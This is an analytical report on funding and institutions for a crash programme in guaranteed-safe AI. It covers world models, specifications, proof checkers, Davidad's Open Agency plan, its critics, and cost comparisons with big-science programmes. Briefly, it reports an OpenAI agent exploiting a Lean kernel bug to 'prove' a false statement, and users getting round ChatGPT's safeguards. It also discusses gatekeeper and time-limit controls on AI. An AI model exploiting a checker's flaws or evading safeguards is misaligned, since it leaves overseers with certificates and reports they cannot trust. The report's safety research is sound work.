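# Funding and Institutions for a Crash Programme in Provably Safe AI

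## What guaranteed-safe AI is and what a programme would have to pay for

Guaranteed-safe AI, which some authors call provably safe AI, is an approach to building AI systems that come with a checkable, quantitative argument that they stay within stated limits. The argument depends on a stated model of the world, much as an engineer's calculation for a bridge depends on assumptions about traffic, wind and steel.

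Most developers of advanced AI rely on testing instead. Their own staff and outside teams look for harmful behaviour, and the developer fixes what they find. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues (2024) object that such testing puts no upper limit on how much harmful behaviour was missed. They cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months before users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They want a much larger research effort on guaranteed-safe AI. How much money a crash programme would need, and which institutions could spend it well, depends on what it would have to fund, which in turn depends on how the guarantee works.

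### World model, specification, verifier

The guarantee has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure for checking whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and how certain that result is.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version. Let $\pi$ be the AI's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it has observed so far. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because nobody can quantify the odds of some events (economists call this Knightian uncertainty). The specification $\psi$ assigns to each pair $(\pi, m)$ a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier $V_\psi$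 computes or estimates that value. The system is guaranteed safe if $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ falls in a permitted range, whether or not anyone understands how the AI works inside.

Verifiers differ a great deal in what they deliver, and the paper ranks them from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier delivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad-hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
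| 3 | Test templates filled in at random, for wider coverage |
| 4 | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs alone |
| 5 | The same search, using the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | As level 7, with a formula for how much a finite run leaves uncovered |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can bring to zero |
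| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only levels 8, 9 and 10 count as strong guarantees. World models and specifications are rated on separate scales, and a high rating on one scale doesn't make up for a low rating on another. A level 9 verifier run against an unaudited black-box simulator could produce a correct proof about the simulator that doesn't hold in the real world.

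Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, defines verification by the question "did I build the system right?" and validation by "did I build the right system?". A proof answers only the first question.

Errors in the world model can also weaken a guarantee quickly. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million and a controller acts ten times a second, the guaranteed probability falls to roughly 37 per cent after about 28 hours, or a million steps. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors do no harm, but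 the proof no longer guarantees it.

### A controller that must hold a frequency

An electricity grid is a convenient small example. Its frequency falls when demand suddenly exceeds supply, and if it stays too low for too long, protective relays cut customers off. Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to prevent this on a simulated local grid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines (*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*). When load jumps, the network makes a turbine release some of the energy in its spinning rotor.

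Their world model is one line:

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Ed(k)$$

Here $x(k)$ contains the deviations, at time step $k$, of the diesel generator's speed, mechanical power and valve position, and of the turbine's rotor speed. The network's signal is $u(k)$. The disturbance $d(k)$ is unknown in advance, so the model's only assumption about it is that it belongs to a bounded set.

The specification has two main clauses. The frequency must never drop below a floor (59.5 Hz in the detailed simulations) under any disturbance in the set, and the system must be stable, meaning that it settles down again.

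For the verifier, the team used a Lyapunov function, $V(x) = x^\top P x$. Like stored energy, $V$ is zero when the system is at rest and positive everywhere else. If $V$ falls at every step, the system has to come to rest. Training adjusts the network and the matrix $P$ together until they satisfy an inequality that guarantees $V$ will fall, provided the network's internal functions stay within assumed bounds.

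So the proof, at roughly level 9, covers stability but not the frequency floor, despite the word "guaranteed" in the title. The inequality doesn't include the disturbance, so it doesn't limit how far the frequency dips before it recovers. To keep the dip above the floor, Kamal and colleagues computed near-optimal responses that respect it and trained the network to copy them. The network copies them imperfectly, and in some runs the frequency fell slightly below the floor. They reply that such short dips rarely trip a relay and that an operator could set the floor with a margin. This is sensible engineering, but the evidence that the frequency stays above the floor still comes from tests rather than a proof. In a more detailed simulation, a disturbance of 0.75 MW took the frequency down to about 59.35 Hz without the network and to about 59.5 Hz with it. Nobody has yet tried the controller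 on a physical grid.

Even a complete proof of both clauses would not have covered voltage, which is not one of the four quantities in $x$. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout "a first of its kind event". ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that it was the first blackout caused by overvoltage. The investigators found several interacting causes, however, and The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) lists the inability to control overvoltage as one "key" factor among them. Even a sound certificate about frequency could not have covered that factor.

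### Proofs and the programs that check them

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software, hardware or a controller does what its specification requires. A finite proof can cover infinitely many situations, usually by means of an invariant. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes an invariant as a property that holds at the start, that no single step can destroy, and that rules out a violation. For the microgrid, it would be a set of states that contains the starting state, that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of, and in which the frequency stays above the floor. Each condition concerns one state or one step, and induction extends the guarantee to any number of steps.

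People write large proofs of this kind in a proof assistant, a program that takes definitions and proofs in a formal language and checks them mechanically. The most important one for this report is Lean, an open-source programming language that is also a proof assistant. The output is a proof certificate, a record of a proof or bound that a small trusted program can check, so users don't have to trust whoever produced it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) traces the idea to George Necula's proof-carrying code of 1997, in which an untrusted software supplier must attach a proof that the software obeys the customer's safety policy.

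The field's economics depend on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, so its work grows with the length of the proof and ends at the last step. Finding a proof requires choosing among many possible steps at every point, most of which lead nowhere, and there is no general rule for when to give up. The microgrid is a small example. Given the finished network and the matrix $P$, a standard routine can test the inequality directly. Finding the two together is a much harder optimisation problem, which Kamal and colleagues attack by adjusting them alternately. Dalrymple and colleagues say a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of code. They therefore consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people who understand the checker don't need to read the proof.

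It is reasonable to let an untrusted AI do the searching, because the checker rejects the result if the AI makes a mistake or cheats.

Kang and Kim list four things that a safety proof depends on but cannot establish: a sound checker, a consistent underlying theory, adequate definitions, and a model that matches the deployed system. Even the checker can be faulty. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed several bugs in its kernel, the small core that checks proofs, after OpenAI's models had helped to find them. An OpenAI agent had used one of the bugs to produce two working proofs of a false statement.

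A more basic objection, which Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. On present evidence he is right about that. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark in which entrants certify the stability of a neural controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions, and even there the designers replaced the drone's equations with a shallow network to keep the problem simple. The *Singapore Consensus*, whose planning committee included three people who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, concedes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave.

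The standard answer to the problem of size is to verify an AI's outputs instead of its weights. A gatekeeper is a system that lets another AI's actions through only if they carry an adequate safety guarantee. The other AI can be as large and opaque as its makers like, but the world model and the specification then have to describe every relevant consequence of every action the gatekeeper might pass.

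### Five kinds of work

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British government programme in this field, divides the work into theory, infrastructure, ways for people and AI to write specifications together, the fit with society, and applications. A programme that starts from nothing also needs proof-writing AI, which it must train or rent. With that added, the work can be regrouped into five budget items that need very different resources: theory and modelling languages, proof tools and libraries, AI that writes proofs, world models and specifications, and demonstrations on real systems.

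Theory comes first because nobody can verify a system without a precise description of it. Real systems mix digital control with continuous physics, and predictable parts with random ones, but each existing modelling language handles only some of this. Ammann wants a common foundation for all of these languages. The work needs little besides a few well-chosen specialists, mostly mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, and more hardware would not make up for a lack of them.

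Proof tools and libraries also mainly need specialists, though more practical ones who can write a fast, trustworthy checker or turn a textbook's worth of mathematics into formal definitions that others can build on. Today's tools are designed for human users. Many AI agents working in parallel would need storage, version control and checking on a much larger scale. Funding would also have to continue after the tools are built because, as the kernel bugs show, somebody has to maintain them.

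Computing power is the main cost only in the third kind of work, AI that writes proofs. Verification has always been expensive because it takes what Dalrymple and colleagues call "highly specialised cognitive labour", and the effort has scaled poorly with the size of the system. They propose a training loop in which one model translates informal mathematics into formal statements (autoformalisation) and another tries to prove them. The checker confirms which attempts succeed, and both models train on the successes. No human has to mark the attempts, so adding processors fairly directly increases how much the models can practise.

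World models and specifications also need specialists, but these are grid engineers, toxicologists and doctors, whom a mathematics institute does not employ. How much they can achieve is the most disputed part of the approach. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the example of proving that a given stretch of DNA is harmless, which he thinks would require simulating entire human bodies, some 36 trillion cells each, for years. A commenter replied that the actual proposal was to check much narrower questions. That reply works for DNA screening but less well for an AI that talks to people all day. Under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, another reader asked how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology. The defenders' best option is to let the model allow a wide range of human behaviour and require safety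 across all of it, which keeps the proof sound but may leave very few actions that can be proved safe.

Specifications also take time to write. Dalrymple and colleagues want them to encode how much risk a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and doubling the budget would not make that deliberation twice as fast. AI can draft a specification or look for gaps in it, but people still have to read it closely, because trust increasingly depends on specifications as machines take over the proving.

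Demonstrations mostly take calendar time. Someone has to persuade the owner of a grid or a factory to take part, install the controller with a monitor and a backup, satisfy a regulator, and then wait while the system runs under real operating conditions. The microgrid controller has not yet gone through any of these steps.

### Crash programmes and vehicles

A crash programme accepts higher cost and some waste to finish sooner. It might pay two teams to develop rival modelling languages at the same time, knowing it will discard one, whereas an ordinary programme would fund one team first and wait for the result. It might also reserve processors before the proof-writing models are ready to run on them.

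A vehicle is the kind of institution that receives the programme's money and does or directs the work, such as a government agency, a company's research team or a new non-profit. Three tests apply to each.

Speed covers how long it takes to get people working after a decision to fund, and how long it takes to stop work that is failing. Access to talent is whether the vehicle can hire the specialists its share of the work needs, at the salaries and on the terms they can get elsewhere. Incentives concern whether the institution benefits from producing what the programme needs. A company may have good reason to train a better prover but little reason to maintain a free library that its competitors use, or to publish a specification that its own product fails.

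## The Open Agency plan: a model of the world for less than the Large Hadron Collider

The world model behind the microgrid controller has four quantities. In December 2022, David “davidad” Dalrymple proposed building one that covers everything a very powerful AI might affect, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The text is terse, and he called it an early draft. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, explained the plan at much greater length in April 2023. Dalrymple proofread their post and wrote much of its appendix.

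The aim is to get through what Dalrymple calls the acute risk period, roughly the years in which somebody could release an AI that causes a global catastrophe. People would use one thoroughly checked AI system to do something big enough to end that danger. "Agency" here means an organisation in which many people and many separate AI programs would divide the work.

### How the plan would work

Language models with nearly human-level general ability would build the world model by translating the useful parts of about two million scientific papers into a formal language, and people would check the output line by line. The model would cover several scales and use the finest ones only where they matter. For a robot in a room, it can usually ignore molecules, but if the room contains a chemistry experiment, it has to include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Kolly and Segerie think the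 model can stop at quantum chemistry, because an AI that has passed the checks would avoid risky physics experiments.

Scientists disagree about many things, so the world model would really be a large set of rival models. Dalrymple wanted to handle this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning with sets of probability distributions. In simplified form, a policy passes if

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{M}} P(\text{every safety condition holds}) \ge p$$

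where $\mathcal{M}$ contains one distribution over outcomes for each rival model and $p$ is the required level of safety. Suppose one model puts the chance of a toxic leak at 1 per cent and another puts it at 3 per cent. The policy then has to be acceptable at 3 per cent, and nobody needs to settle which model is likelier to be right.

The safety conditions are mostly things that must not happen, such as raising anyone's probability of dying. AI programs would help people write these conditions in the world model's language and search for situations that satisfy every condition but that people would still hate. Dalrymple hoped to express most of the conditions in terms of violations of the boundaries that separate a person or other system from its surroundings. He accepted the odd consequence that the system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because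 cancer develops inside the boundary. Different groups would want different conditions, so a bargaining procedure would choose among the policies on offer.

The next step is to train a policy by trial and error inside the world model, then prove that it meets the conditions. A standard technique for such proofs is branch and bound. The checker divides the possible situations into regions, computes a limit on how badly the policy could do in each one, and subdivides any region where the limit is still too high. An AI can suggest which region to split next. A bad suggestion wastes time but never makes the checker certify something false. People would then examine the policy with more familiar methods, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the groups involved would vote on whether to use it.

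The system would be deployed for limited periods. A high-level policy would set tasks for narrow AI agents and train each one with a reward that turns negative if the agent is still working after its deadline. Kolly and Segerie suggest a limit of one minute for the narrow agents and one week for the high-level policy, after which people could start again if they disliked the results. Dalrymple's draft is less cautious and allows the founding coalition to set the high-level limit at "some number of decades".

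### What has to be true

Dalrymple names the assumptions that the plan depends on. One of these, the scientific sufficiency hypothesis, is that people can build a world model accurate enough to end the acute risk period but still understandable to human experts. Kolly and Segerie add that the model must take little enough computation to run that an AI can train in it.

Deontic sufficiency means that a fairly short list of prohibitions would be enough to keep humanity safe, without a full account of what people value. Dalrymple's analogy is that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. He was optimistic about finding conditions that would hold for a few weeks, until someone had a better solution. Kolly and Segerie thought it risky to rely on such a list for decades while the system greatly influenced the world.

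The model-checking hypothesis is that a checker will be able to prove useful limits on a trained policy's behaviour soon enough for a coalition to want to switch to this approach. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and of about a million in 2022. But for policies that act over many steps, model checking worked only in simple environments, and Kolly and Segerie did not know whether it would scale within a few years.

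Dalrymple also assumes that time limits on training can keep the system from entrenching itself, and says he is "pretty confident" of this. If any assumption fails, he expects people to find out before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". If he is right, a funder would risk only money. This is believable for model checking, where failure means that no proof appears. It is harder to believe for deontic sufficiency, because a checker can prove that a policy satisfies a list of conditions even when the list omits an important one, and the proof would not reveal the omission.

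Kolly and Segerie recommend settling two theoretical problems before investing much in the rest of the plan: nobody they knew of had run an infra-Bayesian simulation, and no modelling language was general enough for all the sciences involved. Both problems are cheap to work on, but very few people can do the work. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, estimated that only three people fully understood her series of articles on it.

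### The cost claim

Kolly and Segerie's post gives the estimate of the plan's cost in a single sentence. Dalrymple agreed that the plan "would be one of humanity’s most significant science projects", but believed it would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which cost several billion dollars. The post contains no itemised budget. In May 2023 Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple and Segerie, published a roadmap for a small prototype, also without a budget.

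The sentence also covers only part of the plan. It appears in the discussion of scientific sufficiency, where "this project" means the simulation of the world. Training and checking the policy, running the political bargain and deploying the result would all cost extra.

A rough calculation shows how much even the narrower claim depends on AI doing most of the work. Suppose an expert takes one working day to turn a paper into checked formal content, and costs $200,000 for a year of 220 days. Two million papers would cost about $1.8 billion, less than the collider. At ten days a paper, they would cost about $18 billion, well above the cost of the collider. Kolly and Segerie expect only a handful of the papers to contain crucial information, so far fewer expert days might be needed, but the calculation also leaves out the cost of computing.

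Dalrymple's precedent for human review on this scale is Google, where at least three people review every line of a codebase several billion lines long. Google has shown that such review is possible, but it is one of the richest companies in the world and has been writing that code for more than two decades.

The plan's largest cost might be the revenue that the major labs would give up, which would not appear in a research budget. Kolly and Segerie think the labs would have to agree to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power.

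Other sums in this literature are even less like budgets. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, put the world's economic output for the year at $105 trillion and asked whether ensuring human survival was worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. Their question is about how much people should be willing to pay and includes no estimate of what the work would cost. They also cite an analysis that put all spending on AI safety research in 2023 at under $150 million, so a $1 billion programme would have been more than six times as large as the whole field. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a larger research effort but gives no figure for it in its main text.

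### A consortium by 2029

The appendix to Kolly and Segerie's post has a roadmap for the case in which everything happens as fast as possible.

| Stage | Planned date | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research and small experiments | July to September 2023 | Theory well ahead of prototypes |
| 2. First projects inside AI companies | October to December 2023 | Overtaken by a government programme |
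| 3. A formal agreement among labs to invest more | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | No such agreement publicly known |
| 4. An international consortium to build the system | 2029, with planning from 2024 | Not yet due |

The early dates were never realistic, because they allowed one quarter for the first experiments and had companies starting projects in the next. Dalrymple instead became a programme director at ARIA, a British government research agency, which funded a £59 million programme based on his ideas. In March 2024 he added a note to his draft, in which he wrote that the programme's thesis had largely replaced the draft and that he no longer used "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name.

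One of the two people who wrote the 2023 explanation reviewed it about two years later. He thought that Dalrymple had done much better than expected at winning support and had jumped straight to the third stage, while the technical work was behind. His assessment of the political progress seems too generous. The third stage was supposed to be an agreement among the labs, which Dalrymple had called "the critical thing", and a grant from one government doesn't commit any lab to anything.

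The reviewer's main worry was the complete lack of prototypes. The first stage was supposed to include a toy version of Super Mario built on infra-Bayesian principles, followed by a model of a smart electricity grid. He argued that if the game was easy to build, someone should have built it by then, and if it was hard, people needed to know that. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year replied that he had no idea what such a game could be. ARIA later asked applicants for small, self-contained prototypes and gave Atari games as one example.

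Turan and colleagues planned a prototype much more modest than a simulation of the world. Its simplest world model would be a panel of experts who write down what they expect to happen under each policy. One test problem was dividing a public budget. A language model would turn a description of the decision into a list of proposals and a rule that spending on them may not exceed the budget. An ordinary optimisation program would then search for a division acceptable to everyone. Such tools could be useful to a city council, but they would hardly test whether anyone can model biology well enough to certify a powerful AI.

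Dalrymple had a technical reason for expecting an international consortium. The parts of his design called for different AI techniques, and different labs were best at different ones. He therefore thought it natural for many companies and countries to contribute, as in the Apollo programme or the International Space Station. A plan that depended on perfecting a single artefact would be more likely to end up like the Manhattan Project. This is a good argument for dividing the work, but it doesn't settle who should be in charge. NASA led Apollo and paid the contractors, whereas the station's partners had to negotiate with one another. A crash programme would have to choose between these two arrangements.

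### The case for a short timescale

Several researchers who want guaranteed-safe AI believe automated proof will make it feasible soon. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the training loop for formalising and proving mathematics "may be realizable in the coming years", because working demonstrations already existed for several of its components. They also think much of the cost is one-time. A company has to repeat its safety tests for every new model, but once society has agreed on a specification and researchers have a verification method that scales, checking each new model against the specification should be much cheaper. If they are right, a large initial investment makes more sense than spreading the same money over many years.

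Tegmark and Omohundro, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper, had gone further. They want every dangerous machine to be a "provably compliant system", one that provably meets a formal specification. AI chips would run only programs that come with a proof of safety, and DNA synthesisers and drones would operate only with such a proof. The Center for AI Safety's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably compliant machines could stop this attack at every stage.

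In their scheme, neural networks would discover useful methods, but the programs people finally deploy would mostly be conventional code, which is easier to verify. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same approach, includes a small demonstration using addition, a task very far from what a language model does. A network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted a Python program from it, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set.

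Tegmark and Omohundro were optimistic about timing because finding a proof is a search problem, and AI had recently become very good at search problems such as chess and Go. Provers based on neural networks could prove 56.5 per cent of the theorems in Metamath, a library of formal proofs, in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. Breaking a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If a proof is a string of $2n$ symbols with two choices for each, there are $2^{2n}$ candidates, but two separate proofs of length $n$ have only $2^n + 2^n$ between them. For $n = 20$, this reduces about a trillion candidates to about two million. The difficulty is finding a good place to divide the proof, which they expected language models to be good at.

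Industry would pay much of the cost of this scheme. Tegmark and Omohundro compare it to drug regulation, where companies pay for clinical trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. A public programme would then pay mainly for the proof tools and the standards, but it would also need governments willing to impose those standards on every maker of powerful hardware.

They also argue that nothing weaker would be enough. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This follows from Gödel's completeness theorem, but the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof, which could amount to a list of every possible state, far too long for anyone to find or store. The proof would also cover only the computer, not the world outside it.

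The optimists were roughly right about automated proof. In a reply under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That year, OpenAI's models were good enough with Lean to help find bugs in Lean's kernel. Most of the disagreement is about the world model.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

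One LessWrong reviewer of the Open Agency plan found it "very implausible" that a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider. His test case was a factory in which AI-controlled robots build more robots. He thought a useful AI must be able to do at least this much, and he did not believe anyone could prove such a factory safe by Dalrymple's method. He also noted that most of the technical work had gone into mathematical foundations, and recommended building minimal prototypes instead. He expected these to fail and gave that as a reason to try them early. This is good advice for a funder whether or not he is right, because a working prototype would surprise many sceptics.

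Another commenter had years of experience with quantum chemistry simulations, which work at the finest level of detail the world model is supposed to include. He wrote that, for some problems, computing the motion of the atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide takes days on hundreds of processor cores. Dalrymple never proposed to simulate everything at that scale. But most of the work would then be showing that the coarser models leave out nothing a clever AI could exploit.

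Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* reports that in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, with two billion atoms, which was about the limit of what was possible. Measuring the starting conditions is another obstacle. The paper also reports that by 2024 a Google team had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce about a million times as much.

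Dickson's other main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20 per cent of the risk of failure to software, so even perfect verification would leave the other 80 per cent. Dickson concludes that, at best, researchers will get guarantees about rough approximations of how an AI behaves, and only for short periods.

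Some of this criticism does not apply. Martinez Suñe replied that guaranteed-safe AI does not require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can include probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues had also anticipated the objection that the world is too complex. They say a world model should include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, whether or not anyone writes them down.

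They add that an AI can only be dangerous if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that if such plans are possible, accurate world models are too. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs an accurate model of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that the checker might approve.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers do not have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones with verification in mind. Each branch of engineering already has formal models and rules for safe design. Another commenter objected that each of these models works only in its own domain. The approximations that work for optical fibre are useless for friction, and engineers deal with the gaps by making things stronger than the theory requires.

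Even software, which a formal model can describe exactly, is hard to verify once it interacts with other software. A proof can establish that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that a series of innocent-looking requests from the program will not trigger an unknown bug in a remote database. Defenders of the Open Agency plan answered a similar question by saying that the checker would reject any action if the model could not rule out such an effect. That would be safe, but it might prevent the AI from using most of the internet.

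Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles are fundamental rather than practical. One of his results is that even simplified versions of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the basic problem that chip designers give to their automated solvers is also NP-complete, and the solvers routinely succeed because the cases that arise in practice are much easier than the worst ones.

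Some critics would keep part of the programme. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the biology the programme requires is "wildly past the state of the art", but he broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* regards most of the proposals as undeveloped but thinks the work on software security is worth saving. A programme limited to software would avoid the hardest parts of the world model and could start immediately, but it would give up the Open Agency plan's purpose, which was to certify an AI that acts in the physical world.

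### The problem of timing

Kolly and Segerie worry most that AI able to improve itself would arrive before AI able to build the world model. They think building the world model would require language models more capable than an AI that can write publishable papers on machine learning, and an AI at that lower level could already start to improve itself. Labs would therefore all have to hold back together, just when their models had become most valuable. Turan and colleagues similarly argued that if every major lab adopted the plan, the delay would give people more time to work on safety, but that without such an agreement some labs would find the plan too burdensome and carry on without it.

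Dickson also expects advanced AI to arrive too late to help much with the modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training the automated prover only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact only with a proof checker, so that it learns very little about the world. This precaution cannot work for the AI that writes the world model, because that AI has to know biology, engineering and a good deal about people.

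## What the Manhattan Project, Apollo and other crash and big-science programmes cost

Dalrymple compared his world model's cost with the Large Hadron Collider's (LHC). American politicians who want a big technical programme more often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, and Operation Warp Speed, the US government's COVID-19 vaccine programme, are useful later comparisons. All five did most of what they set out to do, so alone they would make big programmes look too successful. Two less successful American cases, a cancelled collider and the energy research of the 1970s, help to correct for that.

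| Programme | Cost in money of the day | Cost in 2025 dollars | Go-ahead to result | Peak yearly spending | Staff | Final cost against first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2bn | $32bn | 3.5 years (1942–45) | 0.4% of US GDP | – | About 15 times |
| Apollo | $19.4bn to $25.8bn | $145bn to $309bn | 8 years (1961–69) | $3.0bn in 1966 (0.4% of US GDP) | About 400,000 | Near the bottom of the first range |
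| Human Genome Project (US share) | $3.7bn | $7bn | 13 years (1990–2003) | $437m in 2003 | Thousands of researchers | About 10% below, after inflation |
| Large Hadron Collider | CHF 6.5bn | $8bn | 15 years (1994–2009) | – | – | Accelerator about 20% above, as of 2001 |
| Operation Warp Speed | $13bn by the end of 2020 | $16bn | 7 months (2020) | $13bn in 2020 | – | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. Amounts in 2025 dollars are rounded and adjusted for inflation using the US price index for gross domestic product (GDP), which rose by a little under half between 2008 and 2025. The higher figure for Apollo instead uses NASA's index for aerospace projects.

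The Manhattan figures and the lower Apollo figures come from Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a comparison written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. The higher Apollo figures come from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, and the number of people comes from Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019). The genome total is the sum of the yearly amounts for 1990 to 2003 in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget*. The vaccine figure comes from *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

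### What the totals include

The two figures for Apollo differ by more than $160 billion in 2025 dollars, partly because they cover different things. The Planetary Society includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overheads, which would raise the lower figure from $145 billion to about $184 billion. Most of the remaining gap comes from the choice of price index. A GDP index shows roughly how much the country gave up in ordinary goods and services, while an aerospace index is closer to what the same engineers and rockets would cost now. If the cost of hiring specialists in formal proof has risen faster than prices in general, a budget for guaranteed-safe AI based on the GDP index will be too small.

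The cost of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) depends on whether staff are included. *The Large Hadron Collider*, from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives a construction cost of 4.3 billion Swiss francs for materials alone. A CERN breakdown adds 2.2 billion francs for personnel, a third of the resulting 6.5 billion. This total excludes about a billion francs that other institutions contributed to the detectors. At the exchange rate in CERN's *Cost comparisons*, 6.5 billion francs comes to about $5.7 billion in the money of the time. Anyone who says that a programme would cost less than the LHC should say which figure they mean, especially if the programme would spend most of its money on people.

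The best-known figure for the cost of the Human Genome Project is $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars (National Human Genome Research Institute, *Human Genome Project FAQ*), against a forecast of $3 billion. Before adjusting for inflation, the US government spent about $3.7 billion. Both figures are legitimate, but only the first supports the claim that the project finished under budget.

### Starting points and parallel bets

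When President Roosevelt tentatively approved the bomb in January 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for three years but did not know how to make enough fuel. The army therefore paid for two fuels at once, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. At Oak Ridge it also built separate plants for three methods of enrichment. Both fuels worked. The test in July 1945 used plutonium, and everyone who watched could see that it had succeeded.

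The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project could spend 15 times as much because it was secret and the country was at war. By Stine's account, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check" without knowing what it was for. A public programme on AI could not count on this, so it would have to defend each duplicate project to people who could see that at least one team would probably fail.

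Operation Warp Speed did much the same in public. It backed six vaccine candidates that used different technologies, including messenger RNA, modified viruses and purified proteins. Some companies could start from data on earlier vaccines of the same type. The government also took on some of the financial risk of large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. This meant doses would be ready months earlier if a vaccine passed its trial, though they would be worthless if it failed. GAO reports that the companies still gathered initial safety data from small groups before starting their large trials.

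By the end of January 2021, two of the six vaccine candidates had emergency authorisation, each with an efficacy of about 95 per cent in trials. Production was behind, with 63.7 million doses released towards a goal of 300 million, the first of which were to be available by January 2021. Money was no longer the only constraint by then. Staff at one plant told GAO they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that usually arrived in less than one.

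A little probability shows why such duplication can be worth paying for. Suppose each of $n$ approaches works with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$, a single approach has a 30 per cent chance, while six have an 88 per cent chance between them. But suppose all of them also need some common condition to hold, and that it does so with probability $q$. The chance of success is then

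$$q\,[1-(1-p)^n]$$

which can never exceed $q$, however many teams the funder adds. Using several vaccine technologies reduced this problem, because a fault in messenger RNA vaccines would not have sunk the protein ones.

The shared condition is a bigger problem for guaranteed-safe AI. A funder could pay six teams to develop rival modelling languages and might have an excellent chance that one works well. But all six would be useless for certifying a powerful AI if nobody can write an adequate world model in any language. If the chance that somebody can is one half, six teams with $p = 0.3$ have a 44 per cent chance of success, and a thousand teams would have 50 per cent. The next million would be better spent finding out whether the shared condition holds, which is another reason to build small prototypes early.

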